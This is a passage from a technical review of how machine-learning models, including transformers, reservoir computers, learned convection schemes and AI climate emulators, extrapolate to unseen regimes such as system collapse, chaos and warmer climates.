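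Kong, Fan, Grebogi and Lai introduced this parameter input for collapse prediction in 2021. They trained reservoirs at a few safe values of the parameter and then used them to predict the behaviour at unseen values. The same group later found that such reservoirs could locate the threshold accurately from safe data alone. Patel and Ott (2023) applied reservoirs to systems whose parameter drifts with time, and aimed to predict both the tipping point and the behaviour after it. Trede and colleagues object that these methods need favourable data, such as a known control parameter or trajectories that already show the influence of the nearby threshold.

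### Transformers before an unseen collapse

A transformer, the architecture behind large language models, computes its next output from a window of past inputs, using a mechanism called attention to weight each one. *Can Transformers predict system collapse in dynamical systems?* (Zhai, Grebogi and Lai, 2026) compared transformers with reservoir computers on four systems: a three-species food chain, an electrical grid, a laser pulse in an optical cavity (the Ikeda map), and the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which describes an unstable flame front. Beyond a threshold, the predators die out, the grid voltage drops, the laser settles to a constant state, and the chaotic flame front gives way to a regular travelling wave.

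Zhai and colleagues trained each model at three parameter values below the threshold. For the first three systems, they trained 50 models of each type and ran each model from 20 starting segments. They then raised the parameter step by step and recorded where, if anywhere, the model's trajectory collapsed. A collapse counted even if it came far beyond the true threshold, and they gave the transformers a wider search range than the reservoirs.

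| System | Training values | True threshold | Reservoir: runs that collapse, mean threshold | Transformer: runs that collapse, mean threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food chain | 0.97, 0.98, 0.99 | 0.99976 | 100%, 0.99986 | 38%, 1.150 |
| Electrical grid | 2.98968, 2.98973, 2.98978 | 2.98983 | 100%, 2.98983 | 0.1%, 3.026 |
| Optical cavity | 0.91, 0.94, 0.97 | 1.0027 | 100%, 1.0073 | 0%, none |
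| Flame front | 196, 197, 198 | 200.04 | 94%, 200.16 | 30%, 200.33 |

The food chain collapses when its parameter passes a threshold about 0.01 above the highest training value. Some transformers never predicted a collapse, and those that did predicted it on average 0.16 above the highest training value. The main test used a parameter value just past the true threshold, where the transformers' predictions kept oscillating as they had in training.

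The transformers' failure may partly reflect a poorer fit, since their forecast errors inside the training range were already between 4 and 13 times those of the reservoirs. An automated search had also tuned the reservoirs separately for each system, including the strength of the parameter input, while the transformers used the same settings for the food chain, the grid and the cavity. Zhai and colleagues increased the number of training values from three to between 21 and 31, and tried transformers with 0.7 to 15 million adjustable parameters, but none of these changes gave reliable collapse predictions. PANDA, a transformer trained on more than 20,000 chaotic systems, predicted several cycles of the food chain well but could not sustain the right long-term behaviour even below the threshold.

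Zhai and colleagues suggest that a reservoir succeeds because it is itself a dynamical system. Changing p shifts its dynamics smoothly, and its chaotic attractor can disappear much as the real system's does. A transformer with a long window can instead learn to continue recent oscillations, using p only to slightly adjust their size or frequency. They present this explanation as heuristic, and none of their experiments isolates the mechanism.

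### Chaos from non-chaotic training data

Four months later, *Learning Chaos Without Seeing Chaos* (2026) reported nearly the opposite. It describes a transformer with only 8,304 parameters, trained on the logistic map for r between 2 and 3, where every trajectory settles to a single value. In rollouts at higher r, the network produced seven period doublings, up to a cycle of 128 values, and then chaos. The ratio of the last two gaps between doublings was 4.6687, against 4.6691 for the true map at the same stage. Training on r between 2 and 2.5 still gave six doublings. When the researchers shuffled the values of r among the training trajectories, the doublings disappeared, so the network had learned how r changes the map.

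The network reproduced the spacing of the period doublings more accurately than their positions. The first came at r = 2.969 instead of 3, and the seventh at 3.510 instead of 3.570. At r = 3.9, where the true map is chaotic, the network settled into a cycle of three values.

The match with the Feigenbaum constant is also weaker evidence than it looks. With some technical exceptions, every map with a single hump that is parabolic at its peak has the same limiting ratio, and most smooth humps are parabolic there. A network can therefore get the ratio right without having learned the logistic map. *Learning Chaos Without Seeing Chaos* tests this with a family of maps that have a flatter, fourth-power peak and a limiting ratio of about 7.28. The true family went through six verified doublings, but the trained transformer produced only one, and the map it had learned had a parabolic peak.

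An ordinary network without attention did about as well as the transformer on the logistic map. Above r = 3, the distribution of states that the transformer visited was off by 0.028 on average, on a scale where x runs from 0 to 1. The ordinary network was off by 0.023, and a fitted polynomial by 0.002, which is no more than sampling noise. The polynomial can express the logistic map exactly, so fitting it meant finding only a few coefficients.

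Better one-step predictions did not always improve the long-run behaviour. Between 6,000 and 10,000 training updates, the transformer's squared one-step error at unseen values of r fell by more than three quarters. Over the same period, the error in its long-run distribution almost tripled, from 0.030 to 0.087. A developer who chose between these two versions of the network by one-step error would have picked the one with the less accurate long-run distribution.

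### What the training trajectories had already covered

The same study also tested the network on the Lorenz system, three equations that Edward Lorenz derived in 1963 to describe convection in a fluid heated from below. Under weak heating the fluid comes to rest or turns steadily in one direction, but under strong heating its motion is chaotic and its trajectory switches between two loops. The network received the heating and a property of the fluid as control parameters, and was trained only on pairs of values for which the motion eventually settles. It correctly predicted whether the motion settles for 593 of 625 pairs on a grid around the classic chaotic case. In the classic case, the network's largest Lyapunov exponent, the rate at which nearby trajectories separate, was 1.04, while the true value is 0.90.

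The researchers chose both this grid and the displayed network after seeing results over a wider range, so the score shows that such a result is possible, but not how likely it is. The networks did much worse over the wider range, where the true system has a cycle of period two at 358 parameter pairs. The displayed network found 9 of these cycles, and the best of the four networks found 149. None found any of the 22 cycles of period eight.

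A further experiment varied only the heating and split its range into three parts, with one network trained on each. The fluid comes to rest when the heating parameter is below 1 and turns steadily between 1 and 13.9. From 13.9 to 24.1 it can behave chaotically for a long time before it settles. The experiment then tested all three networks at 28 and 32, where the chaos is lasting, from four starting states at each value. The networks trained on the two lower ranges never produced sustained switching between the wings. The network trained on the upper range did so in all eight runs. Its training data contained no lasting chaos, but they could contain short stretches of motion that looked the same, and continuing such motion indefinitely is a smaller step than producing it without any examples.

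Trede and colleagues used their data in a similar way on test systems including the Selkov model, two equations for oscillations in how cells break down sugar. They trained at 15 values of its control parameter between 0.8 and 1.1, where the system comes to rest. They tested between 0.3 and 0.8, where the system oscillates at first as the parameter is lowered, then comes to rest again at still lower values. They recorded only short trajectories on their way to rest, because a noise-free system at rest produces a constant record, which carries no information about how the system responds to a disturbance.

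For each training system, one or two learned numbers, called features, determine the network's weights, so only these numbers had to be extrapolated. After training, Trede and colleagues plotted the features against the control parameter, fitted a simple curve such as a power law or a parabola, and extended the curve to new parameter values. Models with one feature for the position of the equilibrium and another for the motion around it predicted both changes in the Selkov system. Models with a single feature, or with two unrestricted ones, did much worse.

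They also trained models on the Lorenz system at 16 heating values between 5 and 22.5, and tested them at values up to 35. Separate features were not enough there. The models needed a limit on how many weights the parameter could influence, and did best with both measures. The same limit did not consistently help in the Selkov system. A developer could not tell from these results which remedy a new system would need without already knowing how that system behaves in the unseen regime.

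One obstacle remains for any model that jumps from one time to the next. Suppose that a quantity decays at a rate p, so that dx/dt = −px. The equation is linear in p, but its solution after a time step is not:

x(t + Δt) = e^(−pΔt) x(t) = (1 − pΔt + ½ p²Δt² − …) x(t)

The linear rule 1 − pΔt is close to the correct factor, exp(−pΔt), when pΔt is 0.1 (0.900 against 0.905), but much less so when pΔt is 0.5 (0.5 against 0.607). Trede and colleagues prove that a time-stepping model whose local rates of change depend linearly on its feature cannot reproduce the squared term in the expansion of this factor, so its error grows as p²Δt². They use this result to estimate how far such a model can go before its error exceeds a chosen tolerance.

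### A surrogate that has seen collapses

Tipping points are much easier to learn from examples. *Deep Learning Surrogates for Emulating Stochastic Climate Tipping Dynamics* (Hillier, Sleeman and colleagues, 2026) trains a surrogate on two simplified models of the Atlantic overturning circulation, which carries warm, salty water north and returns cold water at depth. The models divide the ocean into four or six boxes that exchange heat and fresh water. Random fluctuations in the freshwater supply make the circulation collapse earlier in some runs than in others.

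For the six-box model, Hillier and colleagues selected 24,909 thousand-year training runs that each had at least one collapse, as only about 1.5 percent of randomly sampled runs would have. The surrogate received 50 years of each test run and the later freshwater fluctuations, and simulated the rest. It predicted 97.7 percent of 389 Atlantic collapses, and its collapse times correlated at 0.93 with the true ones. The 97.7 percent covers only runs that collapsed, so it doesn't measure false alarms. For the four-box model, where half the runs had no collapse, the surrogate predicted the outcome correctly in 395 of 401 runs.

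The surrogate also reproduced the uncertainty in the timing of collapse. Hillier and colleagues repeated each collapsing test case with 1,000 different sequences of fluctuations. Across cases, the surrogate's average collapse time correlated with the box model's at 0.99, and the spread of collapse times correlated at 0.96. The surrogate ran 465 times as fast as the box model.

All of these tests were out-of-sample but not out-of-distribution, since the test runs came from the same range of conditions as the training runs. The results agree with Göring and colleagues, who found that data from one basin leave a model undetermined and that data from both basins quickly fix this. The instrumental record contains no ocean collapse, so training examples of one can only come from a model.

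### Why the transformer results differ

Distance from the training data does not explain why transformers failed in one study and succeeded in the other. The flame-front test was beyond the training range by just over the range's own width, and the other three collapse tests were closer. For the logistic map, the network trained on r from 2 to 3, so r = 4 was one full width beyond the range. Another version trained only on r from 2.9 to 3, which put r = 4 ten widths away, and it still produced six doublings.

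Different standards of success explain a little of the difference. *Learning Chaos Without Seeing Chaos* counts a period doubling even if it occurs at the wrong r, and the first predicted doubling was off by 3 percent of the training width. The same relative error would be enough to miss the collapse in the main food-chain test, which was run only 1.2 percent of the training width past the threshold. But the wider search by Zhai and colleagues would have found a collapse displaced by that much, and most transformers failed there too.

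The two studies also supplied the control parameter differently. Zhai and colleagues attached it to every past state, while the logistic-map network received it as a separate input that attention had to combine with the state. According to *Learning Chaos Without Seeing Chaos*, neither arrangement is more expressive in general, and a fair test would change only how the parameter is supplied, which neither study did.

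Memory and data coverage are more plausible causes. The collapse transformers received up to 512 past states, which allows a network to continue a familiar pattern. The main logistic-map network received only the present state and r, so it had to learn an update rule. A version given 255 past states did badly even inside its training range, but it had trained on sequences of only five or six states on average, so this is a poor test of memory alone. The logistic-map trajectories started from random points across nearly the whole interval, so the training data covered almost every possible x. The network had to extrapolate only in r, and the true output is proportional to r. The collapse transformers trained on long oscillating records and had no data on the collapsed state, which lies outside the range of those oscillations.

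Coverage cannot be the whole explanation, because the reservoirs had no data on the collapsed state either, yet they succeeded. The evidence fits a combined account, in which a model can make up for missing data if it lacks a long window or has suitable internal dynamics, and broad coverage makes the task easier for any architecture. Like the successful transformer, ACE2 predicts from the present state alone. But like the unsuccessful one, it has limited training data. ERA5 follows one path through the recent climate, and nobody can restart the real atmosphere from random states to fill the gaps.

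### From three variables to millions

A global surrogate with 50 variables in each column of a one-degree grid handles more than three million numbers at a time. No archive could cover a space with that many dimensions as densely as a few thousand random starting points cover the logistic map's interval. Reservoirs may not solve this problem, since Zhai and colleagues themselves regard limited size and poor scaling as reservoirs' main weakness.

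The atmosphere's size also helps a global surrogate, because a single global state contains tens of thousands of columns of air, and some of them already resemble those that a warmer climate would produce elsewhere. Small systems such as the food chain have no equivalent, so a transformer's failure on the food chain does not imply that a global surrogate will fail in a warmer climate.

Most of these experiments test whether a model predicts that a regime appears, which it can do correctly even if its thresholds are somewhat off. A climate projection has to estimate how much warmer or wetter a region will become, usually without any change of regime, and a 25% error matters. Most of the experiments also vary only one or two control parameters, whose values are known, whereas a projection involves several forcings at once, and a surrogate may not receive all of them as inputs.

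These experiments show that a surrogate that forecasts accurately in its training regime can either succeed or fail completely outside it. Researchers have to test surrogates on atmospheric data to find out which happens in the atmosphere. The simplest place to begin is a single column of air, because a learned scheme there has far fewer inputs than a global surrogate, and a physics-based model can supply examples from a warmer climate.

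## Learned cloud and convection schemes in warmer climates

A learned scheme uses information from only one column of grid boxes at a time. In *Deep learning to represent sub-grid processes in climate models*, Rasp, Pritchard and Gentine (2018) built one of the first to run inside a global model for several simulated years. Their network's 94 inputs are temperature, humidity and north–south wind at 30 levels, surface pressure, incoming sunlight, and the sensible and latent heat fluxes from the surface. Sensible heat warms the air directly, and latent heat is the energy carried by evaporated water. The network's 65 outputs are the heating and moistening rates at each level, four radiation fluxes and the rainfall.

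Every half hour, the host model calls the network in each column and adds its heating to the heating from large-scale air flow:

T(t + Δt) = T(t) + Δt · [H_flow + H_network(T, q, …)]

Humidity, q, follows a similar equation. If the network returns a heating rate of 2 kelvin per day at some level, the temperature there rises by about 0.04 kelvin in half an hour.

In an *offline test*, researchers feed the network stored columns from the parent model and compare its outputs with the parent's. The inputs are fixed, so an error at one time step does not affect the next. In a *coupled test*, which many papers call "online", the network runs inside the host model, and its outputs change the column it receives half an hour later. A coupled test is therefore a rollout in which the host model's dynamical core also responds to the network's errors.

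The offline score is often R², which is one minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the variance of the true values. A perfect scheme scores 1, and a scheme that always returns the average of the true values scores 0.

### The 2018 warming experiments

Rasp and colleagues trained their network on simulations of an aquaplanet, a planet covered by ocean. The parent model, SPCAM, runs a small cloud-resolving model inside every column, a technique called superparameterization. One simulated year supplied about 140 million training examples. In the training climate, the coupled model closely reproduced five years of SPCAM's climate, including its heaviest rain, and a 50-year run showed no drift in total energy or moisture.

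They then raised sea surface temperatures everywhere in steps of 1 kelvin. The network still did well with 1 or 2 kelvin of warming. At 4 kelvin, it blurred the narrow band of strong heating near the equator and produced unrealistic heating patterns in the lower atmosphere.

In *Using machine learning to parameterize moist convection*, O'Gorman and Dwyer (2018) trained a random forest, instead of a neural network, to imitate a conventional convection scheme on a simplified aquaplanet. A random forest is a set of decision trees. Each tree sorts columns into groups using yes-or-no questions about the inputs, then returns the average training output of the final group. In the training climate, the forest's offline R² was 0.82 for heating and moistening and 0.95 for rainfall, and the coupled run was accurate. In a climate 6.5 kelvin warmer, the forest had no offline skill for heating within about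 25 degrees of the equator, and the tropical errors spread to other latitudes in the coupled run.

Both teams repeated the experiment with other training data:

| Training climate | O'Gorman and Dwyer, 6.5 K warming | Rasp and colleagues, 4 K warming |
|---|---|---|
| Present only | Tropical rainfall changes wrong and much too large | Tropical heating blurred, large temperature errors |
| Warm only | Good in both climates | Good at the equator of the present climate, fails at its poles |
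| Both | Good in both climates | Good in both and at intermediate warming |

The mixed training sets were no larger than the others, so the improvement came from covering both climates. Rasp and colleagues concluded that their network could interpolate between two climates but not extrapolate far beyond a single climate.

The difference between cold-to-warm and warm-to-cold transfer comes from the tropics. On the aquaplanet of Rasp and colleagues, the ocean ranges from 2°C near the poles to 29°C at its warmest, and 4 kelvin of warming raises this range to 6 to 33°C. The ocean between about 16°S and 23°N, a third of the planet, is then warmer than any in the training data from the original climate, and convection is strongest there. A scheme trained on the warm climate has examples of 29°C water, which occurs farther from the equator in that climate.

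O'Gorman and Dwyer confirmed this explanation by training a random forest only on the warm climate's columns poleward of 25 degrees latitude. It failed in the warm climate's tropics but did well in the control climate's tropics.

A scheme trained on a warm climate lacks examples of the coldest conditions, and on Rasp and colleagues' aquaplanet this gap covers about a quarter of the planet. The size of the gap therefore doesn't explain the asymmetry. O'Gorman and Dwyer point out that convection matters less at high latitudes and that temperatures vary more there, which widens the range of training examples. Rasp and colleagues' network probably failed at the poles because it also replaced the radiation scheme, and radiation matters at every latitude.

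### Inputs that stay in range

Warm training data must come from simulations, so a scheme that learned only from observations could not use this remedy. Beucler, Gentine and colleagues (2021), in *Climate-Invariant Machine Learning*, instead applied physically motivated transformations to the inputs so that their distributions change little as the climate warms. To find suitable transformations, they compared histograms of each transformed input across cold, present and warm simulations. Before training a full network, they used a linear regression, which needs little compute, to test whether a transformation improved predictions in the warmer climate. Histograms alone could not identify the best transformation, since one version of the latent heat flux had a slightly better match but gave worse predictions.

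Relative humidity replaces specific humidity. It is the vapour pressure divided by its saturation value:

RH ≈ (R_v / R_d) · p q / e_sat(T)

Here p is air pressure, e_sat is the saturation vapour pressure, and R_v and R_d are the gas constants of water vapour and dry air. Specific humidity rises with warming, while the distribution of relative humidity changes little. Beucler and colleagues also tried the saturation deficit, the amount of vapour the air could still take up, but its range widens with warming, much like that of specific humidity.

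A buoyancy measure replaces temperature. Imagine a parcel of air that rises from near the surface without mixing with its surroundings. Its moist static energy, h = c_p T + L q + g z, stays constant as it rises, where c_p is the heat capacity of air, L the latent heat of vaporization, g gravity and z height. The parcel's upward acceleration at a given level is approximately

B = g (h_parcel − h_sat) / (κ c_p T), with κ = 1 + L² q_sat / (R_v c_p T²)

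Here h_sat is the energy that the surrounding air would have if it were saturated, and q_sat is the saturation humidity. The factor κ is needed because a warmer saturated parcel also holds more vapour, so only part of its extra energy raises its temperature. Subtracting the near-surface temperature from the temperature at each level worked less well, because there is barely any warming at the top of the troposphere, the atmosphere's lowest layer.

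The third transformation divides the latent heat flux by the product of the latent heat of vaporization and the saturation deficit of the near-surface air. The result depends mainly on wind speed, which changes less with warming.

For a worked example, take a tropical column with near-surface air at 300 kelvin, 1,000 hPa and 80 percent relative humidity. In the warmer climate, the near-surface air is at 304 kelvin with the same relative humidity and wind. The air at 500 hPa warms by 6 kelvin, because the tropical atmosphere warms more at height than at the surface, and this pressure level rises from 5,800 to 5,910 metres. The numbers are illustrative:

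| Input | Present column | Warm column |
|---|---|---|
| Specific humidity near the surface | 17.6 g/kg | 22.2 g/kg |
| Relative humidity near the surface | 80% | 80% |
| Temperature at 500 hPa | 268 K | 274 K |
| Buoyancy at 500 hPa | 0.115 m/s² | 0.108 m/s² |
| Latent heat flux | 120 W/m² | 151 W/m² |
| Rescaled latent heat flux | 0.0109 kg/m²/s | 0.0109 kg/m²/s |

The buoyancy barely changes because both energies in its formula rise by similar amounts. The parcel's energy rises from 345.2 to 360.7 kJ/kg, and the energy of saturated air at 500 hPa rises from 339.0 to 353.3 kJ/kg. The parcel would be about 3 kelvin warmer than its surroundings in either climate. If the present column is among the warmest in the training data, the warm column's original inputs lie outside the training range, but its transformed inputs lie inside it.

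Relative humidity and the rescaled flux match exactly only because the example holds relative humidity and wind fixed. In the simulations they match approximately, and the flux transformation is less effective over land, where evaporation does not increase at the same rate as the air's capacity for vapour.

Beucler and colleagues measured the gain on SPCAM aquaplanets, training on a climate 4 kelvin colder than the present one and testing on a climate 4 kelvin warmer. The table gives the square roots of their mean squared errors, in W/m²:

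| Model | Error in cold climate | Error in warm climate |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, original inputs, trained cold | 17.0 | 27.5 |
| Network, original inputs, trained cold | 13.1 | 46.6 |
| Network, transformed inputs, trained cold | 13.0 | 20.5 |
| Network, original inputs, trained warm | 19.6 | 19.0 |

With the original inputs, the network beat linear regression in the cold climate but did far worse in the warm one, where its error grew with further training in the cold climate. The transformations removed most of the added error, bringing it close to that of a network trained on the warm climate. The humidity transformation contributed most. The last row also shows the asymmetry found in 2018, with the warm-trained network losing much less accuracy when applied to the cold climate.

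Researchers have to find such transformations by hand. In *CERA*, Liu and O'Gorman (2025) trained a network to find its own. One part compresses each column into a few numbers per level, and a penalty during training makes the distributions of these numbers more similar between the present and warm climates. A second part predicts the outputs and learns only from present-climate examples. The method therefore needs inputs from the warm climate, but not the correct outputs for them.

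In an offline test with 4 kelvin of warming, the R² of a network with the original inputs fell from 0.72 to 0.26. The score fell from 0.72 to 0.46 for a network using relative humidity and buoyancy, and from 0.75 to 0.53 for CERA, which remained weak in the lowest layer of the tropical atmosphere. CERA's penalty reduces the divergence between the two climates in the domain-adaptation bound, but it cannot ensure that the same compressed inputs correspond to the same outputs in both.

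### Why offline skill does not guarantee coupled skill

The results for transformed inputs and for CERA all come from offline tests. In a coupled run, the scheme's errors change the atmospheric columns. O'Gorman and Dwyer warn that these errors can push temperature and humidity outside the training range, where the errors grow.

A coupled run can fail even if the offline error is zero. Suppose that u and v are the humidity anomalies at two neighbouring levels, and that convection removes each at a rate of one per day:

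du/dt = −u, dv/dt = −v

Suppose also that the two anomalies are always equal in the training data. A network could then learn

du/dt = u − 2v, dv/dt = v − 2u

When u = v, these rates equal the true ones, so every offline test on such data gives a perfect score. But if the host model's winds make the levels differ slightly, the network's equations give

d(u − v)/dt = 3 (u − v)

The true scheme would shrink this difference, but the network multiplies it by about 20 (e³) every day. A difference of 0.01 g/kg therefore reaches 4 g/kg after two days.

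Real humidity and temperature profiles are strongly but not perfectly correlated between levels. Beucler and colleagues found that their network with original inputs linked moistening at low levels to humidity higher up. They suspected that some of these links reflected correlation rather than cause. With transformed inputs, each output depended mainly on conditions near its own level.

A scheme with a lower offline error can also produce a worse climate in the coupled model. Germain, Balogh and colleagues (2025), in *Improvement of a neural network convection scheme by including triggering*, replaced the deep convection scheme of a French global model, ARP-GEM. Deep convection was inactive in about 90 percent of the model's columns, so they added a second network that predicts whether convection occurs. Switching off the second network gave the lowest offline error per column, because the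 scheme then missed no convective events, but it also produced weak convection where there should have been none. In the coupled model, this created too much high cloud, which trapped too much outgoing heat. The version with the second network had a slightly higher offline error but a much better coupled climate.

In *From stable online coupling to decade-long climate simulations*, Sarauer, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) ran a learned scheme for the formation of cloud droplets, ice and rain inside the climate model ICON for a simulated decade. They also report that strong offline performance was not enough, and that physical constraints and repeated coupled tests were the key to stability. *Beyond the Training Data* (2025) takes a more cautious approach in ICON, running a learned convection scheme alongside the conventional one and mixing their outputs according to the learned scheme's confidence.

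Much of the field now trains on ClimSim, a public dataset of 100 million columns from a superparameterized US climate model. *Crowdsourcing the Frontier* (2025), which follows a public ClimSim competition, finds that several network designs can now run stably when coupled to a climate model, although the same design change can stabilise one network and destabilise another. Because ClimSim covers only one unchanging climate, Stanley-Clamp and colleagues used a change of season as a substitute for a change of climate (described in a later section).

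### Coupled runs in warmer climates

The largest coupled warming test of input choices gave a discouraging result. Lin, Bhouri and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-testing the coupled behavior of hybrid physics-machine learning climate simulations*, trained 330 networks for each of four sets of inputs on a present-day SPCAM aquaplanet. They then ran the networks inside the host model with the ocean 4 kelvin warmer. Most runs broke down before the end of the first year:

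| Inputs | Warm runs that completed the year |
|---|---|
| Specific humidity | 4.5% |
| Relative humidity | 13% |
| Relative humidity, plus wind, ozone and the sun's angle | 23% |
| Relative humidity, plus heating and moistening at the previous step | 14% |

Adding relative humidity as an input almost tripled the completion rate, but it stayed low. The input set with wind and ozone completed most often, even though its offline errors in the warm climate were higher than with relative humidity alone. The set with the previous step's heating and moistening produced the most accurate runs, but the networks that did best in one climate were not necessarily the best in the other. Lin and colleagues conclude that these choices help, but that training on several climates is still necessary.

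Two features of the experiment limit that conclusion. Lin and colleagues chose the number of layers, the learning rate and other settings at random, so the percentages describe typical networks rather than carefully developed ones. They also transformed only humidity, not temperature or the latent heat flux.

Germain and colleagues had fewer difficulties in a model with real continents. Their scheme, trained on one year of present climate, ran stably for five years with the ocean 4 kelvin warmer, whichever humidity input it used. With specific humidity, the typical error in the rainfall map rose from 0.65 mm per day in the present climate to 0.98 in the warm one. Using relative humidity instead reduced the warm-climate error to 0.85. It also improved the simulation of heat radiated to space but made the pattern of sunlight at the top of the atmosphere less accurate.

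A version trained on the warm climate worked well in both climates, as in 2018. The task was easier than that of Lin and colleagues, because the network replaced only the heating and moistening from deep convection, and conventional schemes handled the rest.

*A Decadal Hybrid GCM Simulation Using Deep-Learning-Based Cloud and Convection Parameterization* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports the strongest coupled result so far. A neural network trained on one year of present-day SPCAM data replaced the convection and cloud physics in the US model CAM5, which was run with real continents. The hybrid model ran for ten years with the ocean 4 kelvin warmer, without drift in total energy or water vapour. The network received untransformed specific humidity, so transformed inputs do not explain its success.

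Compared with the parent model's warm simulation, the hybrid's rainfall map had an error of 0.92 mm per day, about the same as the 0.89 of CAM5 with its conventional schemes. The hybrid also reproduced most of the parent's response to warming, including stronger warming in the upper tropical atmosphere and heavier extreme rain. For extreme rain, it came closer to the parent than conventional CAM5 did. It ran about ten times as fast as the parent, but only a fifth as fast as conventional CAM5.

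Han and colleagues tested three possible reasons for this success by retraining the network. Besides the present state, the full version receives data from the two previous time steps, including its own earlier outputs. Without this memory, the model crashed after 28 days in the present climate and after 10 days in the warm one. Without inputs for radiation and land cover, it remained stable but overestimated average rainfall in the warm climate by 0.65 mm per day. With half the training data, the temperature errors grew mainly at high latitudes.

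Memory may not be essential in other models. Han and colleagues cite a study with a different host model in which memory improved neither stability nor accuracy, and the networks of Germain and colleagues ran stably without it. The range of the training data may also have mattered. O'Gorman and Dwyer had suggested that seasons would widen the range of training examples, and Han and colleagues trained on a year of data that included both seasons and land, which the 2018 aquaplanets lacked. Nobody has yet separated the effect of the training data's range from that of the network's design.

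Han and colleagues argue that their network learned the physics behind the data rather than only statistical relationships. The close match with the parent's response supports this for temperature, wind and rainfall, but the evidence is weaker for clouds. The hybrid greatly overestimated cloud water, especially at middle and high latitudes, and its tropical air was too dry. Cloud water affects how much sunlight the planet reflects, and so how much it warms. These errors could alter the ocean's warming in a projection with an interactive ocean, but this experiment prescribed that warming.

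## Global models tested with uniformly warmer oceans

A fully learned global surrogate has no host model to carry heat and moisture from one column to the next, so it must also learn from its training data how warming in one place affects another. In the standard check, the uniform warming test, researchers run the model once with ordinary sea surface temperatures and once with those temperatures raised by 2 or 4 kelvin everywhere. They leave sea ice and all other inputs unchanged, then subtract the average climate of the first run from that of the second.

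Climate modellers have compared physics-based models under uniformly warmer oceans since about 1990. The test is easy to set up and the atmosphere adjusts quickly. Theory also explains the main features of the response, so modellers can recognise some of a surrogate's errors even though nobody has observed such an ocean.

### What physics predicts

Land should warm more than the ocean. A few kilometres up, the atmosphere evens out temperature differences, so the air there warms by similar amounts over land and sea. Where convection links the surface to those heights, the moist static energy of the surface air (its heat plus the latent energy of its vapour) must then rise by about the same amount over both:

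c_p ΔT_land + L Δq_land = c_p ΔT_ocean + L Δq_ocean

For example, if ocean air at 300 kelvin and 80 percent relative humidity warms by 2 kelvin at fixed relative humidity, it gains 2.0 kJ/kg of heat and 5.5 kJ/kg of latent energy. Drier land air, at 308 kelvin and a fixed relative humidity of 41 percent, gains only about 3.1 kJ/kg in total for each kelvin, so it has to warm by 7.5/3.1, or 2.4 kelvin, to gain as much.

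The tropical upper troposphere should also warm more than the surface, because warmer rising air carries more vapour and releases more heat when the vapour condenses.

Global rainfall should increase by about 3 percent per kelvin, less than half as fast as the vapour content of the air. Condensation heats the atmosphere, which must radiate that heat away. Average rainfall of 3 mm per day releases about 87 W/m², so 3 percent more rain requires about 2.6 W/m² more cooling. The extra vapour also strengthens the existing contrast between wet and dry regions. With P for rainfall, E for evaporation and α = 0.07 per kelvin:

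Δ(P − E) ≈ α ΔT (P − E)

A region where rainfall exceeds evaporation by 2 mm per day would therefore gain another 0.28 mm per day in an ocean 2 kelvin warmer.

Physics-based models agree much less about clouds. *Global and regional climate feedbacks in response to uniform warming* compares such models and reports considerable differences in regional cloud feedbacks, particularly in how much sunlight tropical clouds reflect. Estimates of how much the tropical overturning circulation weakens also range from 0 to 4 percent per kelvin. A surrogate whose clouds respond differently from those of a particular physics-based model is therefore not necessarily wrong, whereas one that cools the continents almost certainly is.

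### Eight models under one protocol

Six groups submitted eight models to the first phase of AIMIP, the intercomparison of AI models that Henn and colleagues describe. The groups were allowed to train only on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2014 and could not use carbon dioxide as an input. One model, DLESyM, broke the rules by training on data from 1983 to mid-2016. Each model simulated October 1978 to December 2024 five times, with prescribed monthly sea surface temperatures and sea ice. The groups repeated these runs with the ocean 2 and 4 kelvin warmer.

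The table describes the response of near-surface air temperature, which had the same character at 2 and 4 kelvin.

| Model and developer | How it simulates the atmosphere | SST values it receives over land | Response to a warmer ocean |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralGCM and NeuralGCM-HRD (Google Research) | Hybrid with a dynamical core | None; learned land values instead | Ocean air warms by about the imposed amount, land by more |
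| DLESyM (University of Washington, NVIDIA) | Six-hour steps | Interpolated from the ocean, also raised by 2 or 4 K | Ocean air warms by about the imposed amount, land by more |
| ArchesWeather and ArchesWeatherGen (ArchesWeather group) | One-day steps | Fixed average | General warming, no extra warming over land |
| ACE2.1-ERA5 (Allen Institute for AI) | Six-hour steps | None; predicts land temperature itself | Ocean air warms too little, land cools |
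| cBottle-1.3 (NVIDIA) | Separate snapshots | Fixed at 290 K | Ocean air warms too little, land cools |
| MD-1.5 (University of Maryland) | One-month steps | Fixed average, marked as missing | Ocean air warms too little, land cools |

NeuralGCM and NeuralGCM-HRD share one simulated atmosphere and differ in output resolution, so they count as one result. GFDL-CM4 was the only physics-based model used for comparison, and only with a 4-kelvin run. Rainfall varied among the surrogates too, but most of those that output rainfall produced more of it in the tropical belts where winds converge, as GFDL-CM4 did.

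The ArchesWeather models get some parts of the response to a warmer ocean nearly right and others wrong. Their developers, Singh, Brunstein and colleagues, compared them with several physics-based models in *Evaluating Skill and Stability of ArchesWeather and ArchesWeatherGen under Multi-Decadal Climate Simulations* (2026). When the ocean was 4 kelvin warmer, near-surface air in the physics-based models warmed by 4.48 kelvin on average. ArchesWeatherGen ran stably but warmed by less than 4 kelvin. At some latitudes, its response to 4 kelvin of ocean warming was close to its response to 2 kelvin, which suggests it was levelling off.

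In ArchesWeatherGen, humidity about 3 km up near the equator nevertheless rose by 6.1 percent per kelvin, close to the 7 percent expected from the saturation formula. It rose much more in the two physics-based models in that comparison. All three models moved the southern jet stream towards the pole.

In *A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles*, Landsberg, McAfee and colleagues (2026) measured how much five of the AIMIP models differ. They left out cBottle-1.3 and MD-1.5, two of the three that cool the land, partly because each model's five runs differ too little from one another. They also subtracted each model's average at every location to remove constant biases. The remaining variance between models in monthly land temperature rose from 0.73 K² (a standard deviation of 0.85 K) in the training period to 1.42 K² (1.19 K) with an ocean 2 K warmer, although the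 uncertainty ranges overlap slightly.

The models barely diverged in 2015–2024, the ten years withheld from training, when the variance was 0.69 K². Agreement among surrogates on recent withheld data is therefore poor evidence that they will agree in a warmer climate. With the ocean 2 kelvin warmer, even the five runs of ACE2.1-ERA5 diverged from one another, though they differed only in starting date, by a few days.

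### What the models receive over land

Sea surface temperature has no value over land, but most networks need a number at every grid point. Developers handled this so differently that the AIMIP models were not all tested in the same way.

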